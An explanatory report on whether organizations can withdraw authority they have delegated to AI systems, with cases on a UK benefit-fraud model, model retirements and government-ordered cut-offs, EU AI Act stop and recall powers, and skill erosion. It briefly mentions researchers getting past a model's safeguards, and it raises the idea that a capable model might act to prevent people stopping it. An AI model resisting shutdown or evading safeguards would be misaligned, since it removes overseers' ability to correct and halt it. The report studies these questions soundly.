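# Whether authority delegated to AI can be withdrawn once workflows depend on it

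## What withdrawing authority means, and who assumes it stays possible

Organizations now let AI systems settle many decisions that employees used to make, such as which payments to hold back or which job applicants to interview. Delegated authority is the power an organization gives a system to carry out actions, or to settle decisions in practice, without a person deciding each case. Withdrawal means ending or reducing that authority. The deployer is the organization that uses the system in its work, and the provider is whoever makes or hosts the system. Sometimes they are the same organization.

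People who think about AI policy often assume that deployers can withdraw the authority they give an AI system. If the system proves biased, dangerous, or not worth the money, they expect the people in charge to switch it off and staff to go back to doing the work themselves. This is plausible for a system installed last month, but less obvious when an organization has used the system for years, reassigned the staff, and dropped the old procedures.

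### A worked case: advances on a benefit

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people with low or no earnings. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before the first payment arrives can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Some requests are fraudulent, and according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record dated December 2025, a machine-learning model scores requests for signs of fraud as they come in. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. DWP hides the score and mixes in a control group of other requests, so the employee does not know whether the model picked a case.

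Before DWP introduced the model, it required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. According to the BBC's news report on the algorithm, *Universal Credit*, DWP had already suspended some in-person benefit checks during the Covid pandemic, so the model did not simply replace staff.

DWP says the model involves no automated decision making because a person always decides on a referral. That is accurate for refusals, but DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) compares the waiting time for referred requests with the time for requests "approved automatically", which apparently no employee decides. So DWP has delegated the choice of which requests a person examines to the model and other fraud controls. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, uses a distinction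 that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. DWP staff hold all the formal authority over refusals but have little say over which requests reach them.

Switching the model off looks easy, because DWP lists no third party in its operation and the Universal Credit system just makes a software call to the model for each request. DWP would also lose little money directly. Its most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Civil Service World, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). That is at most £1.7 million a year, or about 0.2% of the value of the advances, though the figure excludes any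 fraud the model deters.

If each of the old checks took half an hour (a guess), restoring 1.4 million of them would take 700,000 staff hours a year, or over 400 full-time posts. The wages would come to far more than £1.7 million. Officials consider requiring evidence from everyone, but reject it as inefficient for DWP and burdensome for honest claimants.

DWP staff also judge a random sample of requests, which would help the department withdraw the model's authority. The sample shows that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk, so DWP knows roughly what it would lose. A deployer with no such sample would have to guess at the loss.

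### Reversion, substitution and narrowing

Withdrawal can take several forms. The working categories below are specific to this reference and do not come from an established literature.

*Reversion* is withdrawal in which people take the work back. At DWP, staff would again verify every claimant's circumstances. In *substitution*, another automated system takes over, such as fixed rules or a different model. *Narrowing* leaves the system in use with less authority. DWP could keep the scores but have an employee approve every payment, or it could confine the model to the largest advances.

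Retraining is none of these, because the system's authority stays the same. DWP's 2025 assessment found that its model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet staff rejected the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. For some age groups, a higher referral rate went with a lower rate of correct referrals, and officials conceded that the model was not working as well as they would expect. They decided to keep it running and retrain it.

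Without these distinctions, figures on discontinued systems are hard to interpret. An article in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, quotes a minister's statement to Parliament that DWP had deployed 58 automations, of which 38 were active. For the 20 no longer running, staff may have taken the work back, newer software may have taken it over, or the task may have disappeared. Only the first, reversion, would show that people could still do the job.

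Lawyers and legal scholars have begun to treat narrowing an agent's authority as a separate remedy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through private law, starts from revocation, by which a principal ends an agent's authority at common law. Under the proposal, if full termination would cause significant loss, the parties instead narrow the agent's scope on terms they agreed beforehand. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on AI agents that act inside a person's online accounts, treats revocation as part of delegation itself, because without an effective way to revoke, the arrangement starts to look like a transfer of the account.

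### What the normal-technology thesis claims

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will stay controllable. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it. They see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of".

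Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But greater capability leads to a loss of control only if capable systems first acquire power and that power then causes the loss. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent capable systems from acquiring power, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make even very powerful systems act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can be prevented and want to intervene at that step. DWP's fraud model, for example, would gain no power by becoming far more accurate if it could still only refer requests to staff.

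*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the core of the thesis. Benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, which gives organizations and policymakers many points at which to shape the outcome. Many of the limits on AI's power also are, and should be, outside the systems, where improving a system's design can't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour controls such as audits, monitoring that lets people step in when needed, circuit breakers that halt operations past a safety threshold, and limiting a system's access to what its task requires. They are sceptical of having a person approve every action, because that person tends to start approving actions without checking them, or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor.

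Do they claim that an organization can take back what it has delegated? Nowhere in Part II, on control, or Part III, on risks, do they state this. Several passages come close:

- They imagine a robot that, told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, ignores traffic laws or tries to steal. This would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". But the robot is at an early stage of adoption, and nobody depends on it yet.
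- They credit the threat of licence revocation with restraining self-driving car companies, and cite Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind Waymo. There a regulator withdrew permission from a company whose passengers had other ways to travel.
- They recommend designing systems so that state-changing actions are reversible. That means undoing something a system did, which is different from taking over its job.
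- They expect that having AI complete larger tasks end to end will be a constant temptation, and that the resulting safety risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". This is about how much authority organizations hand over in the first place.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay assumes that delegation can be revoked and does not argue for it. The assumption matters because monitoring is of little use if the person who spots a fault can't realistically act on it. Their list of systemic risks, which runs from entrenched bias to mass surveillance, omits dependence on AI systems and the loss of human skill. They also set military AI aside. They do describe the essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, though. *Behavioural feasible set* identifies much the same assumption across the standard theories of delegation, which is that the organization ultimately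 sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them.

A defender could fill the gap with their claim that AI will spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to preserve alternatives. I think the history they cite supports the opposite conclusion.

Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their layouts around the production line and changed how they organized, hired and trained. A factory rebuilt this way could not easily have gone back to steam. If AI follows the same pattern, organizations will gain the most from it where they have changed the most to use it, and the old way of working will be hardest to restore in those same places.

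The main published reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, comes from forecasters who expect much faster progress. They think control without alignment suits an early period, while AI remains close to human level. They also argue that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, often without asking their institutions, and cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys probably asked different things. To the extent that doctors do adopt AI without asking, withdrawal gets harder in a way the DWP case does not show, because the hospital never made a decision to delegate that it could reverse.

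### Stopping, continuing and choosing

Discussions of withdrawal often conflate three questions: whether anyone can stop the system, whether the work can continue without it, and whether anyone will choose to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risk, shows why they should be kept separate. An organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. On this account, the important question is whether delegation can be reversed in practice, which a nominal right to withdraw does not guarantee. Dependence is not inevitable, because independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make an interruption less disruptive.

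Stopping an AI agent depends on who holds the credentials, who runs the hardware, and what the contract allows. Even then, there can be a gap between the legal end of the agent's authority and the moment it stops operating. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme in which a log records these as two events and measures the interval between them.

Whether the work can continue depends on the fallback, meaning how the work gets done when the system is unavailable. A fallback needs enough people who know how to do the work. Whether the work can continue also depends on what counts as the work. If DWP turned its model off tomorrow, it could keep paying advances and its other fraud controls would still operate, but it could not check everyone's circumstances without many extra staff.

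Choosing to stop requires someone who notices a problem, has the standing to act and will accept the consequences. A firm whose rivals keep their systems may decide that it cannot stop. The DWP officials who found the disparities also judged them a minimal concern. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, describes the same model as riddled with bias in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, and puts its use at almost a million requests a year, a number DWP withholds. The two sides disagree about whether there is good reason to withdraw the model, which is a separate question from whether DWP could.

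### What would count against the assumption

Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with forecasters from the opposing camp published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agree that their view has failed or is no longer useful if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. The statement defines strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. This test measures capability, so it would not detect a case where a government department could no longer manage without an ordinary fraud model.

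The assumption about withdrawal needs its own test. Put in a form that evidence can bear on, it holds that a deployer which has come to depend on an AI system can still end or reduce the system's authority, can keep the work going at a tolerable standard, and will do so when it has good reason. Evidence against it would include:

- deployers that tried to stop a system and failed, or found parts of it still running afterwards;
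- deployers that did stop, and whose staff then could not bring the work back to its earlier standard within a year or two;
- managers who concluded that a system was doing more harm than good, had the means to stop it, and kept it because they could not face running the service without it.

DWP's decision to keep its model does not belong on this list, because officials believed that it worked. Some other cases will be ambiguous. Successfully replacing one system with another shows that the deployer could leave the first, but it is little evidence that people could do the work. Requiring a person to approve each action does not narrow a system's authority in practice if that person approves all of them, a criticism Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make of this kind of oversight.

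Cancelled systems are also a biased sample. They are easy to find, but they are probably younger and worse than average. Organizations that never tried to withdraw authority because it looked hopeless have no cancellation to count. We will therefore learn more from how long a system had been in use and what happened to the staff who used to do the work than from the number of cancellations.

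## Who is able to switch an AI system off

DWP lists no outside company as involved in running its fraud model, so the department that might want to stop the model also runs it. Many other deployers send requests to a model on another company's servers, use a model that came with a phone or laptop, or download a model and run it themselves. The arrangement determines who can stop the system and who can do so against the deployer's wishes.

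### Three ways to run a model

The most capable commercial models usually run on servers owned by the provider or a cloud company such as Amazon. The deployer's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the provider checks a key that identifies the customer before the model answers. The deployer can stop using the model without anyone's permission by deleting the key or removing the calls from its software. This takes minutes if the deployer knows where all the calls are, but a large organization may not know.

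After the US government restricted one model in June 2026, Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for calls to it. It also advised them to check for model aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that might still direct requests to the model. The law firm warned that an intermediary supplier could keep sending requests to the suspended model unless the customer took steps to prevent it.

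The provider of a hosted model can also stop it, by rejecting the deployer's access key or removing the model from its service. The deployer has no copy of its own to run instead. A cloud company that resells the model can cut off its customers in the same way, and a government can order either company to do so.

A model stored on a device, such as a phone, laptop or car, can answer without a connection. Whoever holds the device can switch it off or delete the app. The provider has no server to shut down, so it has to disable the feature on the device itself, usually with a software update or a licence check. A deployer with thousands of devices in the field has the same difficulty, and may need days or weeks to reach them all. Devices that stay offline keep a working copy. Some products answer simple requests locally and send hard ones to a server, so cutting off the server could leave them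 able to answer only the simple ones.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. A deployer that runs the model on its own hardware can stop it by ending the process and deleting the files. The developer can take down the download page or claim that a user has broken the licence, but it cannot switch off or delete a copy that someone has already downloaded. If the deployer rents its hardware, the hosting company can close the account, but the weights are ordinary files that the deployer can move to another host. A court or regulator can also order a deployer within its jurisdiction to stop using the model.

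| Arrangement | How the deployer stops it | Who else can stop it | How fast | Copies that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | Deletes the key or removes the call | Provider, cloud host, or a state acting through them | Minutes to hours | The provider's own |
| On a device | Disables or deletes the app | The device's user; the provider, through an update or licence check | At once on one device, weeks across many | Those on offline devices or devices without the update |
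| Open weights, run by the deployer | Ends the process and deletes the files | Hosting company, if any; a state with power over the deployer | Minutes on the deployer's machines | Everyone else's downloads |

The power to stop a system and the power to keep it running are therefore separate. A cloud customer can stop using a model at any time, but the provider can also end the service overnight. An organization that runs open weights can stop just as easily and the developer cannot cut it off, but nobody can recall every copy if the model turns out to be dangerous. There is thus reason to prefer open weights if the main concern is depending on a supplier, and the provider's servers if it is stopping a harmful model everywhere. A capable model might also act to keep people from stopping it, though the published accounts of the cut-offs below describe nothing of that kind.

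### GPT-4o: a retirement that took two attempts

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, after a flood of requests from paying customers. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

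OpenAI had complete technical control over GPT-4o because the model ran on servers it managed. However, OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had told it they needed more time to move important uses, such as generating creative ideas, off the model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o protest against the removal of GPT-4o, found two sources of resistance. Some users had built the model into their work and experienced its removal as a loss of productivity. Others had formed an emotional bond with it. Taking away users' choice of model turned individual complaints into a protest about fair procedure and autonomy.

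*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the protest movement by theme. The largest group, about 30%, dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Another theme covered notice periods, the pace of retirement, and whether the replacements were ready. People who post in a protest are not a representative sample of users, so neither study shows how common dependence on the model was.

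OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day. This figure probably understates demand if it counts free users, who could no longer choose the model.

OpenAI had not deleted GPT-4o, either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use it through the API after ChatGPT users lost access. Organizations whose workflows rely on older models can keep using some of them for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, but GPT-4o is no longer included. A customer of a hosted model can therefore lose the exact version it has tested even while the provider keeps a working copy.

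### When a government causes the cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that was available only to a small group of partners. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig call the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

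The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall, saying that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models whose developer publishes the weights. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is right, the government shut off the model it could reach while others kept copies of a model that could find the same vulnerabilities. An order to Kimi's developer would not have deleted those copies.

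The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access on each platform. Anthropic had also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The restored service blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its software against the June release would have had reason to test it again.

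Few organizations can have become dependent on a model within three days, and Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. The episode therefore shows how fast a state can act through a provider, but gives little evidence of how disruptive a cut-off would be after years of use. However, Greenberg Traurig cautioned that even switching to another available model might require reassessing validation procedures, customer commitments and sector rules. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also came under pressure, with a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

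A 2025 case involves much deeper dependence, though on ordinary office software rather than AI. Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook and Teams. *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, in Outlook Business, reports that the refiner turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, for interim communications.

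The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) includes a statement in which Nayara complained that Microsoft was restricting the refiner's access to its own data and tools despite "fully paid-up licences". A substitute supplier could carry new messages without being able to restore the old ones. The refinery also cut its output in this period, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts.

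Nayara sued Microsoft, and the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing. Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favour (WorldECR, 2025), but Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the company withdrew its case once it had its services back. Microsoft mentioned continuing talks with the EU about keeping the service going, in a statement quoted in Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The court apparently never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service. The lawsuit may have helped Nayara, but a deployer that can't function without the service for the length of a lawsuit needs a faster remedy.

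### Cursor: a cut-off that never happened

Cursor is a code editor that lets software developers use AI models from several providers, so its users depend on contracts between Cursor and those providers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, gave notice that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

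OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company cancelled its contract with Cursor because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days. It would not supply new models during that period, so Cursor's customers would have begun to fall behind well before the shutoff.

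Customers could have kept some of the service by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying OpenAI directly. But *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists features that would not have worked this way, including autocomplete, background agents and automations. Developers could still have asked an OpenAI model questions in the editor. Work that ran without a person asking each time would have had to move to another model or stop, and losing that work matters more to a deployer that has delegated authority.

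Cursor itself had less at stake. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at about 5%. Tom's Guide reports this as a share of model traffic, while Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports it as a share of customers.

OpenAI extended access past 12 November and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new deadline. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the newer GPT-6 family. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. The companies have not explained these protections in detail or, as The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*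 notes, published the financial terms.

It is unclear why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic reports a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to abandon a popular coding tool while trying to raise revenue before its stock market listing, but nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, OpenAI had also come to depend on the arrangement.

The length of notice made a large practical difference in these cases. Cursor's customers had 76 days to try out a replacement, while Fable 5's customers had no notice and could only use whatever already worked. For this reason, some financial regulators require banks to plan their exit from important suppliers in advance.

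Each time, the obvious replacement was other software, whether GPT-5, Opus 4.8, Rediff's email or the other models in Cursor. These cut-offs are therefore evidence about whether users can switch to another system, not whether they can go back to working without one. The same is true of the Pentagon's removal of Claude, although there the deployer ordered the change.

### What European law allows

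The United States used export controls against Fable 5, and the EU used sanctions against Nayara. Neither relied on a law written for AI. The EU does have such a law, the AI Act. Three of its articles deal with stopping a system, and each assigns a role to a different party.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people a deployer assigns to oversee a system must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

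Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The Act uses "withdraw" more narrowly than this report does, to mean preventing further supply of a system. Recalling a system means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The distinction matters most for open weights, because a developer can withdraw a model by taking down the download page but has no practical means of recalling it.

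An amending law delayed both articles. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a deployer in Europe that wants a stop control on such a system has to get it through its contract or some other law.

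Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request that a provider comply with its obligations or reduce a serious systemic risk that the Commission's evaluation has identified. It can first open a dialogue with the provider, and can accept binding commitments instead of making a request. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

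Such a measure could take effect on a hosted model as quickly as the American directive did, and would put the model's customers in the same position. None of the three articles requires a deployer to keep people who could do the work after the system stops.

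## How people lose the skills they would need to take the work back

A deployer that switches off an AI system can return the work to people only if some of them can still do it. Skill erosion is the loss of a person's or team's ability to do a task because a system has been doing it. It can happen even while everyone who used to do the work is still employed there.

Relying on AI can weaken skills people already have and keep others from learning them. A doctor with twenty years' experience may get worse at spotting growths in the bowel after a year with software that points them out. A younger colleague who trained with the software may never have learned to spot them alone. The two problems are easy to confuse because both doctors will miss growths without the software. Some practice should bring back much of the experienced doctor's skill. The younger doctor has to go through the training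 that the software replaced, which will probably take far longer and needs a teacher who still has the skill.

### How the erosion happens

The simplest cause is a lack of practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers compared programming with and without AI. They reported that with AI they broke large problems into smaller parts less often, were less likely to step through code line by line in a debugger to find faults, and reviewed less of their colleagues' code. These self-ratings are evidence that people practise less, but they don't show that anyone has become worse at the job.

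Supervising a system can give a person some practice, but only if they follow what it is doing. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had airline pilots in a simulator report, about every two minutes, what kind of thing they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot flew a programmed route, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without computed guidance.

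Newcomers have a different problem, because AI can answer the questions they used to learn by asking. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, a 2026 interview study of junior software developers, the juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still asked about business rules and overall software design. Most said that they learned less deeply from AI than from reading and trial and error, and one called what it teaches "much more forgettable". A few set rules for themselves, such as never using a function they did not understand, but employers can't count on everyone doing that.

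### Skills that never form

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers learn with AI. Their 52 participants had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

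The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI hit more errors and had to fix them themselves.

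Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. These groups are tiny, though. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked only conceptual questions may already have been keener to learn.

More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and those without AI did better at every level of experience. Long-serving staff, too, can therefore fail to learn the skills their work has come to require since the AI arrived. A deployer that still employs everyone who did the job before may find that they only know how to do an older version of it.

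The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user than a chatbot does, but they did not test this.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on nearly 1,000 high school pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes that each had four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but withheld the answer, and a control group had no AI.

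During practice, the chatbot GPT Base raised pupils' grades by 48%, and another chatbot, GPT Tutor, raised them by 127%. The researchers then took both chatbots away. Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than a control group that had never had AI. Those who had practised with GPT Tutor only matched the control group, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

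The pupils were learning the material for the first time, so the experiment has no bearing on how adults lose skills they already have. But it suggests that an employer can't judge from trainees' AI-assisted work what they could do alone. If the employer promotes them based on that work, it may not discover that they can't do the job alone until it tries to withdraw the system.

### What happens to trained people

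The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted work before and after the centres adopted the software.

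*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports figures from a study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In the three months before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

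The fall could have other causes. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find. Detection could also vary with the season, or have been declining already. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload might have left doctors rushed or tired, causing them to miss more. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, still thought the study was the first with real-world data that might indicate deskilling in colonoscopy.

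A Norwegian trial came closer to testing withdrawal, because the doctors stopped using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

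| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly worse than before they first used it. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the inexperienced group's results before and after were almost identical, so there was no sign that the software had taught them to find more polyps.

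Pedersen and colleagues point to timing to explain why the Polish doctors apparently got worse when the Norwegians did not. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Deskilling may therefore fade once people stop using a system, which would make the system easier to withdraw.

However, the trial did not record a decline followed by a recovery, so this remains a guess. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, and may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted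 detection, but Pedersen and colleagues say that growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

None of the colonoscopy studies measured how quickly a decayed skill returns with practice. The delegation they studied was also mild, because doctors still operated the camera and looked for growths themselves while the software ran. The staff who review suspicious requests for DWP also still judge each case that reaches them. An employee whose whole task has passed to an AI system gets no such practice. The Norwegian result is therefore encouraging for systems that assist people, but it is a poor guide to what happens after several years of full automation.

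### Unable or unwilling

People who do worse without AI may have lost the ability to do the task, or they may not want to make the effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate the two in online experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked through a series of problems with an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave them three more problems. A control group never had AI. Everyone could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

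| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

By subtraction, skipping accounts for about half of the shortfall each time, and wrong answers for the rest. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because its screening removed people who couldn't solve easy problems from the control group but missed similar people in the AI group who had got the answers from the assistant. When Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

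In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked it for hints or clarification. Like Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference.

The sessions lasted around 15 minutes in total, too short for people to have forgotten how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI changed people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone felt harder. If so, the experiments mainly show a loss of persistence. The researchers tested people immediately, so the experiments can't show how long that loss lasts. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of motivation, since people skip problems they don't know how to solve.

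Some of the clearest evidence of professionals' unwillingness to work without AI comes from a failed experiment. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, wanted to update its earlier finding that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. From August 2025, it paid 57 developers to work on tasks they chose from their own projects, and it randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task they submitted.

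More developers than before declined to join METR's study of how much AI speeds developers up, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of the participants METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR concluded that its data no longer reliably showed how much AI speeds developers up.

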